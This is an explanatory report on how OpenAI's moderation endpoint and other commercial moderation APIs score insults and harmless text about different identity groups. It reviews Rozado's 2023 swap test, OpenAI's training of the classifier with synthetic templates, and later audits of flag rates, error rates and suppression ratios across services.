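The brief's chart titles refer to the "likelihood" that the filter flags a sentence as hateful, but the axes show the average hate score, which is a different quantity. Rozado also writes that the endpoint often flagged a statement about one group but not the same statement about another, yet the brief gives no flag rates. Its example is a screenshot in which the endpoint flags a derogatory comment about women but not the equivalent comment about men. In *The dangers of politically biased AI*, a 360info article for general readers, Rozado again wrote that the endpoint more frequently classed demeaning statements about women, liberals and Democrats as hateful.

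Rozado knew the difference between scores and flags. In his February post, quoted in *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 30, 2023* (2023), a thread on the forum The Motte, he explains the role of the threshold.

Under the bell-curve assumption, a standardised difference of 0.58 gives a flag-rate gap between close to zero and about 23 percentage points, depending on the threshold. The gap is largest when the threshold lies midway between the two averages. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the true gap could lie outside this range.

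The doubt is greater for political groups, because Democrats and Republicans are among the lowest-scoring terms in the test. If nearly all the sentences about them scored below the threshold, the endpoint would have flagged sentences about each party at almost the same rate. Rozado deposited his test in a public repository, so other researchers have a starting point for checking his averages.

### Groups or words

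Different words for the same group often ranked far apart. "Blacks" came 2nd and "African Americans" 19th. "Arabs" came 13th and "Middle Easterns", an odd phrase that few people use, came 33rd. "Rich people" and "wealthy people" mean the same thing but came 64th and 78th. The brief doesn't include the average scores, and a gap of many places may reflect a small difference in score. Even so, a gap between two groups may come partly from the choice of terms.

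This is a particular problem for the comparison of women and men, because Rozado used only one term for each and did not test "females" and "males" or "girls" and "boys". The result is very secure for the words "women" and "men", but less secure for insults to women and men in general.

Some groups had several terms with consistent results. Gay people had four, or five with "lesbians", and all of them were in the top 12. "Elderly people" and "old people" were neighbours. On politics, the left-wing term scored higher in all four matching pairs:

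- "Left-wingers" came 47th and "right-wingers" 69th.
- "Left-wing people" came 49th and "right-wing people" 59th.
- "Liberals" came 58th and "conservatives" 66th.
- "Leftists" came 61st and "rightists" 70th.

Both terms for Democrats also scored higher than both terms for Republicans, so the direction of the political difference does not depend on the choice of a single word. But wording mattered here too, since "leftists" scored lower than "right-wing people".

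A more basic gap in the design is that every sentence was an insult. Without neutral or friendly sentences for comparison, the test cannot show which of two explanations accounts for a high average. The classifier may have been better at recognising abuse of disabled people, or it may have given higher scores to any sentence containing the word "disabled", as Perspective did with "gay" in 2017. The ranking gives some support to the second explanation. "Non-disabled" came 23rd, above "whites", "Christians" and "men", although people must very rarely be insulted for not having a disability. "Straight people" and "cisgender people" also ranked in the upper half. These terms may have scored high because hateful text often mentions disability and sexuality.

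The two explanations have opposite consequences for the highest-scoring groups. Rozado describes them as the groups the system is most likely to "protect" (his quotation marks). If their high scores came from the identity term alone, harmless comments about disabled or gay people would also have been more likely to be blocked. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) later tested five moderation systems for this problem, including OpenAI's endpoint, using seven datasets and nine identity groups. It found that, across the systems, identity-related speech was wrongly suppressed more than other speech, except for a few groups that are not marginalised. The study used a later version of the endpoint, so it cannot establish what happened in January 2023.

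Rozado's best defence is a robustness check, in which he reports similar results with other sentence templates and with lists of between 26 and 820 negative adjectives. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a few peculiar words in the main list, or from adjectives that people mostly use about women. But he gives no numbers for these variants, so readers cannot tell whether the gaps stayed the same size or only kept their direction. The check also does not address the choice of identity terms or the missing flag rates.

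### The search for a replication

No independent researcher appears to have published a direct replication of the test. OpenAI has since upgraded the endpoint, so rerunning Rozado's sentences now would test a different classifier. The closest evidence comes from studies that used other methods.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested a later version of the endpoint, text-moderation-007, on real comments that Jigsaw had collected and labelled by the group they mentioned. They compared the share of comments that the endpoint marked as unsafe. Unlike Rozado, they used the endpoint's own verdicts, so their results are differences in flags:

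| Trait | Comparison | Difference in share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | heterosexual people and all others | 13.2 points |
| Gender | men and all others | 7.4 points |
| Ethnicity | white people and all others | 5.1 points |
| Disability | physical disabilities and all others | 3.3 points |

The endpoint's flag rates differed between groups in ordinary comments, but the comments about some groups may have been more hostile, so these figures do not show that it treated equally hostile comments differently. The measure also omits the direction of the difference, so the 7.4 points could mean that the endpoint flagged more comments about women or more about men. The disability comparison covers only disabled people, so it provides no evidence about the 22-place gap between "disabled people" and "non-disabled" in Rozado's ranking.

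Achara and Chhabra found larger differences between groups for OpenAI than for Perspective, Google Cloud or Clarifai. Google Cloud's differences were close to those of a classifier that guesses at random. This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because Google Cloud marked far more of the comments as unsafe. The researchers counted a comment as unsafe if it scored high in any of Google Cloud's sixteen categories, some of which only identify a topic.

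In their data, the gap for one trait also depended on what else a comment mentioned. In comments that mentioned both gender and sexual orientation, the gap for sexual orientation rose from 13.2 to 17.1 points, while the gap for gender fell to 5.6. Rozado tested no combined terms such as "gay men" or "black women", so his ranking cannot show the effect of combining identities. Hartmann and colleagues came closer to his method by using swapped sentences to audit five services, including OpenAI's.

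### How the result was reported

Press reports often confused the moderation endpoint with ChatGPT. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Popular AI Less Likely To Flag ‘Hateful Content’ That Targets Whites, Republicans*, which covered the February post, said Rozado had fed prompts to ChatGPT, but he had sent the sentences to the classifier that OpenAI uses to screen text. The headline also grouped white people with Republicans, although they are 25th and 77th in the March ranking. White people scored below black people but were still in the top third of the list. The article says that neither OpenAI nor Rozado responded to requests for comment.

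The brief made the confusion easier by combining the moderation test with a separate experiment on the chatbot. Rozado had given ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, 14 of which classified its answers as left-leaning, and described the experiment in a journal article, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (Rozado, 2023). A chatbot's opinions on taxes and abortion are not evidence about how a hate classifier scores insults, even if the same company made both systems. The Manhattan Institute (2023) presented the two findings together in its press release and linked them to a warning that the Biden administration's equity policies could embed political bias in AI systems at federal agencies, although Rozado had not tested any government system.

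Some of the details changed further as the story spread. Khanal (2023), in *ChatGPT allows hate speech against GOP*, retold a New York Post article for the website TechStory and wrote that OpenAI had designed its technology to be more forgiving of "hateful right-wing speech". This reverses the finding, which was about insults aimed at the right. Khanal also wrote that ChatGPT was particularly harsh on the middle class, but Rozado had found that the endpoint gave low hate scores to insults about them. The article does report that Rozado told the Post he "was not cherry picking specific examples" and had tested more than 6,000 sentences about each group.

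The test cannot support the claim that OpenAI designed the difference, because a swap test shows what a classifier does but not why. Rozado did not claim to know the reason. He suggested several possible causes for ChatGPT's political answers, including the internet text it learned from, the people who rated its responses and the developers' decisions, intentional or not. He mentioned the company's filters only in connection with the developers' decisions. A commenter on The Motte proposed that developers might have fixed complaints about one group at a time without checking the others. OpenAI's own account of its training data suggests a more specific possible cause, since its engineers had used artificial sentences very similar to Rozado's to train the classifier.

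## How OpenAI trained its filter and what it changed later

OpenAI opened its moderation endpoint to developers on 10 August 2022, five months before Rozado's test. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced it in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, along with a technical paper on how the classifier was trained. The paper defines hate as abuse of certain groups that OpenAI had chosen, and describes artificial insults used to teach the classifier which targets count. If those insults named women but not men, they could have produced a gap like the one Rozado measured. OpenAI has not published the list of groups. It has since replaced the classifier, but has not published scores by target group for either version.

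### "Specific chosen groups"

In the technical paper, Markov and colleagues define hateful content as threatening, insulting, derogatory or otherwise abusive content that targets "specific chosen groups", or members of those groups because of their identity. They don't name the groups or reproduce the detailed labelling instructions that OpenAI's annotators used.

The definition covers mild insults as well as threats. One subcategory is for calls to violence, and another is for derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements. Neutral statements about a group are acceptable, and so is quoting hate to comment on it. The paper gives "[group] are dishonest" as a milder counterpart of "kill all [group]". Many of Rozado's sentences therefore probably counted as hateful under OpenAI's policy when they targeted one of the chosen groups, and the filter was meant to give such sentences high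 scores.

OpenAI's guide now defines hate using a list of traits instead of groups. A trait such as gender covers both men and women, whereas a list of groups can include women and leave out men. If "women are selfish" scores higher than "men are selfish" today, the gap conflicts with OpenAI's definition. In 2022, the same gap might have followed from the policy. But the paper's wording is ambiguous, and the annotators may already have worked from a list of traits.

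OpenAI tried to limit the influence of annotators' own opinions on the labels. It held regular sessions on ambiguous texts and on cases where annotators and internal auditors disagreed, and then made the instructions more precise. To the extent that this worked, differences in how annotators labeled texts about different groups would come more from OpenAI's written rules than from the annotators' politics.

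### Early faults

Earlier versions of the classifier scored the text "black women." as hateful with high confidence, although it contains no insult. They could also mark "all immigrants." as hate. Markov and colleagues trace the second error to the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase were hateful. One of the four safe examples was a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants will land you in jail. Jigsaw's researchers had described the same mechanism for "gay" in Wikipedia comments.

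To find such errors, the engineers used an automated procedure that deletes pieces of a training text until the model's prediction falls below 0.8. The remainder shows which words the model relied on. On average, the procedure cut texts from 722 characters to 16. The engineers estimated that about 97 percent of these remainders really were unsafe, but they based the estimate on keywords and other companies' classifiers. If those classifiers also over-scored identity terms, as Perspective had, the check could have missed some of the same errors.

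Human testers also found that the classifier gave high hate scores to texts with a "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. It gave high hate and violence scores to texts with the word "black", even when the sentence was "I hate black cats!"

The 21 examples with "all immigrants" came from HateCheck. That test set includes abuse of women and Muslims but has no sentences about men or Christians, so it gives a classifier unbalanced training examples. Markov and colleagues don't report how many HateCheck sentences they used, so how much this affected the filter is unknown.

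### Selfish people and selfish blankets

The engineers' remedy was to write training sentences of their own:

1. They collected templates that tended to get high hate scores, such as "[subject] is selfish", "[subject] is foolish" and "[subject] is narrow-minded".
2. They filled the blank with a real demographic attribute, such as "Latino", and labelled the sentence hateful.
3. They filled the same blank with the name of a random object, such as "black blanket", and labelled the sentence safe.
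4. They added the sentences to the training data and trained the model again.

The engineers wanted the classifier to learn that only the combination of a group and an insult is hateful. It learns from a safe sentence about a black blanket that the word "black" alone doesn't make a text hateful. It learns the same about "selfish" because that word appears under both labels.

Within the templates, however, the label depends only on the subject. Every adjective is negative, so a classifier could label every sentence correctly by recognising the subjects that name a demographic group and ignoring the adjectives. It would need other examples, such as neutral sentences about the same groups, to learn that the insult matters too.

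Markov and colleagues measured the result by average precision, which summarises how well a classifier separates hateful texts from the rest across all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and a perfect classifier has an average precision of 1. They tested experimental models on real traffic from OpenAI's customers, and trained each model three times. They also tried domain adversarial training, which pushes a model to process public texts and customer traffic in similar ways.

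| Training data | Ordinary training | Domain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.491 |
| The same, plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.476 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled texts from customer traffic | 0.843 | 0.818 |

The synthetic examples raised average precision on hate by 0.134 with ordinary training but lowered it slightly with the adversarial technique. Labelled customer traffic helped about twice as much as the synthetic examples.

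The 69,000 examples probably also included much more than insults to groups. Adding them raised average precision for sexual content involving minors from 0.592 to 0.779, and sentences about selfish people and blankets are unlikely to have caused that. The 0.134 gain on hate therefore does not isolate the templates' effect.

None of these figures measures bias. Average precision pools hateful texts about all groups, so it can rise while the gap between women and men widens. Markov and colleagues write that the synthetic data reduced bias "to some degree", but they don't report scores by group before or after the change.

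OpenAI's researchers also acknowledge that they "could not fully eliminate the issue". The model might still give higher hate scores to texts with the word "gay" and higher sexual scores to texts with the word "her", which they attribute to social bias in internet data. They also warn of false positives in discussions of groups that are often targets of hate. They do not discuss whether the classifier might be more lenient toward insults to men or conservatives.

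### The unpublished fill-in list

The templates could explain some of Rozado's results, depending on which groups OpenAI put in the blank. If the list contained "women" but not "men", the classifier would have learned from labelled examples that "women" followed by "selfish" is hateful and that "blanket" followed by "selfish" is safe, but it would have had no such example for "men". It might have treated "men" like "women", since both words refer to people, but it would probably have given the insult to men a lower hate score. "Republicans" or "rich people" would have resembled the listed groups even less.

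OpenAI's customer traffic was mostly much longer texts, so the templates were probably the closest matches to Rozado's sentences in the training data. His test was well suited to detecting any effect the fill-in list had on scores.

In an UnHerd article (2022) published a month before that test, the mathematician and writer Brian Chau drew attention to the template passage. He objected that the filter would probably treat accurate survey results as hate, such as a finding that people in one country describe themselves as more selfish than people elsewhere do. He attributed this to discrimination law and outside organisations rather than the politics of OpenAI's employees. As evidence, he cited another paper with an OpenAI author, which recommended the legal idea of protected classes as a starting point for thinking about bias in language models.

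A list based on protected classes would fit the low hate scores for wealthy people and university graduates. It would explain the gap between women and men only if OpenAI had listed women but not men, or had used women much more often. Such a list would include neither political party, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans probably came from something else, such as the internet text on which OpenAI first trained the underlying GPT model.

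The labelling instructions could have had a similar effect without templates. If the instructions limited hate to the chosen groups, annotators would have marked insults to anyone else as safe in ordinary texts too.

Another possible cause is the way OpenAI picked texts for labelling. Hate is so rare in customer traffic that a random sample of 2,000 texts would contain about three hateful ones. Markov and colleagues therefore combined random sampling with texts that the current model scored above a threshold or close to 0.5, which raised the expected number of hateful texts to about 62. This method probably corrected over-flagging more easily than under-flagging. If the model wrongly gave high scores to harmless texts about gay people, many of those texts would go to annotators, who could correct the labels. But if it wrongly gave an insult to men a score of 0.05, an annotator would see that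 text only if random sampling happened to pick it.

OpenAI could do much to settle the question by publishing the terms in its templates and how often it used each. If the templates caused the gaps, the groups that appeared more often should generally have scored higher. A more conclusive test would be to train one classifier with the original templates and another with both groups in each pair equally represented, keep everything else the same, and run a swap test on both. If the gaps were smaller in the second classifier, the unequal templates had contributed to them. Outsiders could try this with an open model and their own lists of terms, but they would learn only whether unequal templates can cause such gaps, not whether they did at OpenAI.

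Another, weaker test needs only access to the endpoint. If the templates matter, the gaps should be larger for "selfish", "foolish" and "narrow-minded" than for equally harsh adjectives that OpenAI did not use. Nobody can now run this test on the January 2023 classifier. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 27 October 2025 as the shutdown date for the last of the text-only models.

### The statement of February 2023

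On 16 February 2023, soon after Rozado posted his results, OpenAI published a statement on bias, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* In it, OpenAI called any biases that emerge from ChatGPT's training "bugs, not features" and promised to work on "glaring and subtle" ones. It also promised clearer instructions for the people who review ChatGPT's responses, and some aggregated information about who they are. OpenAI released part of the reviewers' guidelines, including the instruction not to favour any political group.

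The statement does not mention the moderation endpoint or insults to different groups. Its reviewers rate ChatGPT's answers, a separate task from labelling text as hateful. Bass (2023), in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone that its maker just publicly promised*, describes the statement as a reaction to reports of errors and inappropriate conversations. Rozado's findings may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI did not address them in the statement and does not appear to have addressed the group findings directly since.

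### A category for everyone else

In January 2023 the endpoint had no harassment category. Markov and colleagues had trained one, but OpenAI held it back for further work. UnHerd's list from December 2022 has seven categories: two for hate, two for sexual content, two for violence and one for self-harm. The endpoint could therefore flag an ordinary insult to Republicans as hate or, in practice, not flag it.

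OpenAI added a harassment category to its filter before September 2024. The current definition covers harassing language towards "any target", whereas the 2022 paper described content that might torment or annoy individuals. The filter can now give "Republicans are selfish" a low hate score and still flag it for harassment.

The new category could also make a gap in hate scores between women and men matter less in practice, if the endpoint flagged insults to men as harassment instead.

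### From text-moderation to omni-moderation

During 2023 and most of 2024, the endpoint ran on a series of text-only models. Customers could request a model by a label such as "text-moderation-latest", and OpenAI could point that label to a newer model. If an audit recorded only the label, readers cannot tell which classifier it tested. In January 2024, AI News (2024) reported "more robust content moderation capabilities", probably referring to text-moderation-007, the last model in the series.

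OpenAI launched omni-moderation on 26 September 2024. It is based on GPT-4o, accepts images as well as text, and adds two categories for advice on illegal acts. In its announcement, OpenAI compared the new model with text-moderation-007 in 40 languages. The new model did better in 98 percent of them and scored 42 percent higher overall. The announcement has no comparison by target group.

Twenty months later, on 2 June 2026, OpenAI published information for developers that gives the model's average precision in each category. It links to the same public test set that Markov and colleagues had released in 2022, which allows a rough comparison:

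| Category | 2022 model | omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hate with threats | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |

The newer model was much better at recognising harassment and violence but no better at recognising hate. The change in definition may be part of the reason. If the labels in the test set still follow the rule about chosen groups, a model that applies the newer definition would be marked wrong wherever the two differ. The figures don't show whether the gaps between groups grew or shrank.

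The same document's short section on fairness repeats the 2022 passage about selfish people and black blankets almost word for word. It credits "an earlier version of the model" with the improvement from 0.417 to 0.551 and doesn't make clear whether the same sentences were used to train omni-moderation. It says the models may be biased, but omits the examples of "gay" and "her" and OpenAI's admission that it could not fully eliminate the problem.

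Omni-moderation is still the current text model, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists no successor up to late November 2026. OpenAI has added other safety tools, including open-weight models that judge text against a policy the customer writes, and an image classifier for child sexual abuse material. Since June 2026, developers have also been able to get moderation scores and a chatbot's response in a single request, without calling the moderation endpoint separately.

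OpenAI offers a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, that customers can request by name to keep the model's behaviour consistent. Perspective's users never had this option. A warning on OpenAI's developer forum, *Choose the latest Moderation model*, shows that after the launch of omni-moderation, requests that named no model still went to text-moderation-007. Auditors who didn't name a model in late 2024 may therefore have tested the old classifier without noticing.

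### The missing before-and-after test

No one, including OpenAI, appears to have published a before-and-after test of the same insults. Later audits include OpenAI's endpoint. One of them, a comparison of seven systems described by the Annenberg School for Communication, found large differences in how the systems treated identical hate speech about different groups. But that audit used its own sentences and groups, so it can't show whether a gap in Rozado's data has closed.

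The old model is gone, so a before-and-after comparison would have to use Rozado's data for the old scores. A researcher could send his sentences to omni-moderation and check whether insults to women still tend to score higher than the same insults to men. Subtracting the old score gap from the new one would be misleading, because OpenAI recalibrated the scores in 2024. It would be safer to compare the order of the groups, or the share of matched sentences in which one group scores higher.

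## Five commercial APIs tested on templates and real posts

Rozado tested only one service, so the results could not show whether other companies' classifiers treat groups the same way. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent the same texts to five services: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud's text moderation and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. When they swapped words for marginalised and dominant groups, words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores on all five services. Words for Latino and Asian people had little effect and sometimes lowered the scores. OpenAI's endpoint showed the smallest gaps. The gaps were generally smaller in hateful sentences than in harmless ones, so the audit is better evidence of over-flagging than of unequal treatment of insults.

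The audit took more than five million queries. The researchers ran the swap test and measured error rates in March and April 2024, and got consistent results when they repeated both in June and July. In July and August they looked for the words that caused the errors. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) had already reported preliminary results for the four services other than Perspective.

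### Thirty-four pairs of words

The swap test used 34 pairs of terms, each matching a term for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group, such as "woman" and "man", "jew" and "christian", "gay" and "straight", or "latina" and "white woman". The researchers put these terms into two kinds of text. The first was Jigsaw's 2017 Identity Phrase Templates, which average five words. The second came from HateXplain, a collection of human-written posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or not. The researchers selected posts that contained one of the 34 terms for marginalised groups, averaging 20 words per post, and replaced the term with its counterpart.

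| Group | Terms | Template pairs | Pairs from real posts | Hateful share of the real posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA+ | 12 | 13,626 | 552 | 76% |
| Latinx | 5 | 4,542 | 45 | 76% |
| Muslim | 4 | 1,514 | 4,140 | 97% |
| Jewish | 4 | 1,514 | 953 | 89% |
| Disability | 4 | 0 | 31 | 45% |
| Female | 3 | 1,514 | 2,294 | 71% |
| Black | 1 | 1,514 | 1,053 | 71% |
| Asian | 1 | 1,514 | 122 | 63% |
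| Total | 34 | 25,738 | 9,190 | 85% |

Some of the samples are very small despite the large totals. Only about 11 of the real posts with Latinx terms were harmless, and only about 120 of the 4,140 with Muslim terms. Only 17 of the 34 terms occur in the templates, and these include none of the four disability terms ("disabled", "disability", "disabilities" and "handicapped"). Hartmann and colleagues therefore drew no firm conclusion about disabled people. The templates do cover disability, but with other words. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* counts 4,542 sentences about it in the same set, enough for three terms, so a different word list would have allowed the templates to test disability too.

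The origin of the real posts is slightly uncertain. *Watching the Watchers* also reports 9,190 pairs, but says they came from MegaSpeech, a collection partly written by AI. Two unrelated collections are unlikely to produce the same total, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The examples printed in the later paper look like real posts because they contain slang and lack punctuation in places.

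### The counterfactual token fairness score

For each pair of sentences, Hartmann and colleagues calculated a counterfactual token fairness (CTF) score:

CTF(t) = s(t, dominant term) − s(t, marginalised term)

A negative CTF score means the sentence about the marginalised group got the higher hate score. For example, if a service gives a sentence a hate score of 0.30 with "straight" and 0.45 with "gay", the CTF score is −0.15. The researchers then averaged the CTF scores for each group and service, separately for hateful and harmless sentences.

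Each service returns scores for several categories, so a sentence's score in the study is the highest among the categories chosen as the best match for the dataset's labels. A sentence could therefore get its score from a hate category with one group term and from an insult category with the other. This measure is closer to what a customer would see after combining several categories, but it doesn't show which category's score changed with the group.

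One harmless template, "Being … is fun", shows how the calculation works. The scores are averages over the services.

| Marginalised term | Score | Dominant term | Score | CTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | +0.12 |
| Latinx | 0.24 | White | 0.33 | +0.09 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | +0.02 |
| Female | 0.16 | Male | 0.18 | +0.02 |
| Jewish | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.04 |
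| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Muslim | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 | −0.06 |

### Results by group

Across all sentences, most marginalised terms scored higher than their counterparts, though often only slightly. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ terms, which scored higher on every service and in both kinds of text. Most of this effect may come from the word "gay", which had an average CTF score of −0.24, compared with −0.05 for the wider LGBTQ+ label. If the second figure is the average of all nine LGBTQIA+ terms in the templates, the other eight averaged about −0.03.

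A difference of 0.24 is large enough to change many moderation decisions. For example, it would raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.25 to 0.49, past a threshold of 0.40. Jigsaw's researchers explained in 2017 how a classifier learns to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues were surprised that the providers had apparently not corrected the problem seven years later.

The gaps for women and black people were small. Latinx terms scored lower than their white counterparts in most samples and on most services. Some effects were specific to one company. Amazon had the largest gaps, for Muslim and Jewish terms, but these gaps disappeared in hateful sentences. Microsoft and Perspective gave lower scores to real posts with Latinx and Asian terms than to the same posts about white people, although these samples were among the smallest.

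### Why the gaps shrink on hateful sentences

Hartmann and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to saturation, since other words had already pushed the scores of hateful sentences close to the maximum.

The hateful templates were mostly harsh, such as "Dishad is a dumb black", "you are a shitty muslim" and "destroy all women". Each was paired with the same words about a dominant group. The small gaps within these pairs are reassuring for severe abuse but less informative about mild insults such as "women are selfish".

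The audit also compared only scores in the swap test, not flags, so it doesn't show how often changing the group changed the verdict.

### The effect of the comparison term

The CTF score depends as much on the dominant term as on the marginalised one. In the "fun" example, "white" scored 0.33 and "male" scored 0.18. "Asian" looks favoured because its counterpart is "white", but its score of 0.21 is higher than that of "male". Perspective had reacted strongly to "white" in 2017. If other classifiers do the same, the positive scores for Latinx and Asian terms may reflect over-scoring of text about white people more than leniency towards hate against the other two groups. The gap for "black" may likewise be small because both words score high.

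Several pairs also change more than the group:

- "Latino" becomes "white man", which adds a word and makes the sex explicit.
- "Trans" becomes "straight", although trans people can be straight.
- "Arabic" becomes "christian", which replaces a language or culture with a religion.
- "Disability" becomes "ability", which has nearly the opposite meaning.

The results from real posts are the hardest in the audit to interpret, because swapping one group for another can change a post's meaning. One post complains that Muslim immigration and "the muslim world" are harming Christians. After the swap, it complains that the Christian world is harming Christians, which makes no sense. An API might reasonably give the second version a lower score because the meaning has changed. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that real posts can interact with particular terms, and consider the swap more reliable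 on harmless text.

### Error rates by group

To find errors, Hartmann and colleagues also compared the APIs' classifications with human labels in four collections of texts. Google had the most false alarms. One collection, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written texts that express prejudice without slurs. Its sample contained 400 texts about Jews, half of them toxic. Google classified 385 of the 400 as toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

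Perspective made the opposite mistake on ToxiGen, missing 75.4 percent of the toxic texts but wrongly flagging only 1.2 percent of the harmless ones. Microsoft missed 63.9 percent of the toxic texts and Amazon missed 51.9 percent.

OpenAI's printed figures for ToxiGen, 5.6 percent false alarms and 33.2 percent missed, look much better but don't fit its accuracy of 70.3 percent. In a sample that is half toxic, the two error rates should add up to about 59 percentage points at that accuracy, but these add up to only 39. *Watching the Watchers* gives 33.2 percent false alarms and 56.0 percent missed, which add up to about 89. The numbers fit if the false alarm rate was 3.32 percent and the miss rate was 56.0 percent, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. If so, OpenAI missed more than half of the toxic texts, slightly more than Amazon did.

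Across the collections, false alarms were especially common in texts about black and LGBTQIA+ people. The services more often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, and Microsoft did particularly badly on the last two groups. This matches the low scores for Latinx and Asian terms in the swap test. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few examples of hate against these groups. If they are right, how often a word appears in hateful training examples may explain both why the services under-flag abuse of Latino people and why they over-flag harmless mentions of gay people.

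Amazon and Perspective had the most balanced results across groups, perhaps partly because the test data overlapped with their training data. Jigsaw published one of the four collections, Civil Comments, and Amazon classified 92.2 percent of it correctly but only 70.4 percent of ToxiGen. Hartmann and colleagues suggested in 2024 that Amazon probably trained its classifier on Jigsaw's data.

### Tracing false alarms to words

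The researchers used SHAP to find out which words caused the mistakes. SHAP divides a classifier's score among the words in a text by hiding different combinations of words, recording how the score changes, and averaging each word's effect. This requires many queries for every sentence, so they applied it only to misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain. Even so, it took more than a million queries, and the requests to Perspective and Microsoft ran continuously for two weeks.

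Identity terms were among the main causes of false alarms on every service. On ToxiGen, the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". "Gay" was also in the top five for Google, Microsoft and Perspective on HateXplain. Identity terms made up 26 of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false alarms on ToxiGen. The lists also include "christians" and "caucasian", so the problem is not limited to words for marginalised groups.

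By contrast, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of missed texts that were prejudiced but not openly abusive.

Two of the researchers also read a random sample of 928 false alarms and sorted them by cause. Neutral sentences that the service had apparently flagged because of an identity term made up 27 percent of Microsoft's sampled false alarms, 20 percent of Amazon's, 18 percent of Google's, 15 percent of OpenAI's and 6 percent of Perspective's. Jigsaw's work on identity terms may explain Perspective's lower share. These are shares of each service's false alarms, so they don't show how often each service flags neutral sentences about a group.

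The same reading suggested that the error rates count some correct flags as false alarms because the dataset had mislabeled the posts. The researchers judged that 13 percent of the posts counted as false alarms for Perspective and 10 percent for OpenAI were hateful, compared with 2 or 3 percent for each of the other three services. They were unsure about another 9 to 17 percent, depending on the service.

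### Why Google's error rates and swaps disagree

Google's API did no better than guessing at separating hateful from harmless texts about Muslims. Its pinned AUC was 0.50 on ToxiGen and 0.42 on HateXplain, and guessing gives 0.50. Hartmann and colleagues found no large gap when they swapped Muslim terms for Christian ones, although these scores had led them to expect one.

The two results are compatible, because a swap compares a group only with its counterpart. Suppose a harmless sentence scores 0.70 with either "Muslims" or "Christians", and the threshold is 0.50. The service wrongly flags both versions, but the CTF score is zero. The error rates and swap results can also differ because they come from different texts. ToxiGen's sentences contain names, places and paraphrases that the templates lack, and any of these could raise the score.

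The researchers favour this second explanation, suggesting that words such as "Islam" caused Google's false alarms, not the terms for Muslims themselves. "Islam" was one of their 34 terms, but the templates contained only one of the four Muslim terms, so most of the evidence from swapping terms would not reflect the effect of "Islam".

Google's topic categories, such as Religion & Belief and Health, are another possible explanation. The audit lists all sixteen of Google's categories but doesn't specify which ones went into the score. If the topics were included, harmless texts about Jews or Muslims would score high because they are about religion, and swapping in "Christian" wouldn't change the score. Texts about disabled people, for whom Google also had an extreme false alarm rate, would score high for health.

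A customer who uses only Google's Toxic and Derogatory scores might see far fewer false alarms than *Watching the Watchers* reports. The words behind Google's false alarms included "tax", "weapon", "mormon", "hindu" and "drunk", which look more like topics than insults. And when *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* used the highest of all Google's category scores, harmless template sentences about Christians and about other religions had the same median score, 2.16 times that of all harmless templates. However, *Watching the Watchers* reports that Google's high false alarm rate persisted when the researchers changed the selection of categories, although they could not rule out a mistake of their own.

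### Summaries of films and television episodes

A single identity term may matter less in a longer text than in a template sentence or online post. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* tested this on summaries of films and television episodes, because writers increasingly use AI systems whose output passes through moderation filters. It covered OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective, Google Cloud and two language models used as moderators: Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude, which was given a short moderation prompt.

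The researchers collected plot summaries from Wikipedia and two film databases. They treated a summary as acceptable if the film or episode had an age rating suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds. A summary usually omits details that affect the rating, so a service that flags one of these summaries has probably made a mistake. The summaries and a test set published by OpenAI totaled 23,722 texts. The researchers also used about 544,000 shorter texts, mostly online comments.

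They tagged the texts for nine groups and compared each group with the whole dataset:

suppression ratio(g) = share of acceptable texts about group g that the service flags ÷ share of all acceptable texts that it flags

A ratio of 2 means that the service wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as texts in general. For Google and Perspective, the researchers divided median scores instead of flag rates. These are the ratios for the summaries and OpenAI's test set:

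| Group | OpenAI | Claude | Llama Guard | Google | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5.05 | 2.96 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| Women | 2.95 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| White | 1.75 | 1.09 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Non-white | 2.95 | 1.53 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Christian | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| Non-Christian | 4.35 | 2.26 | 2.35 | 3.58 | 1.19 |
| Straight | 1.98 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
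| LGBT | 1.64 | 1.32 | 0.98 | 1.23 | 0.93 |
| Disability | 2.88 | 1.28 | 0.56 | 1.31 | 0.97 |

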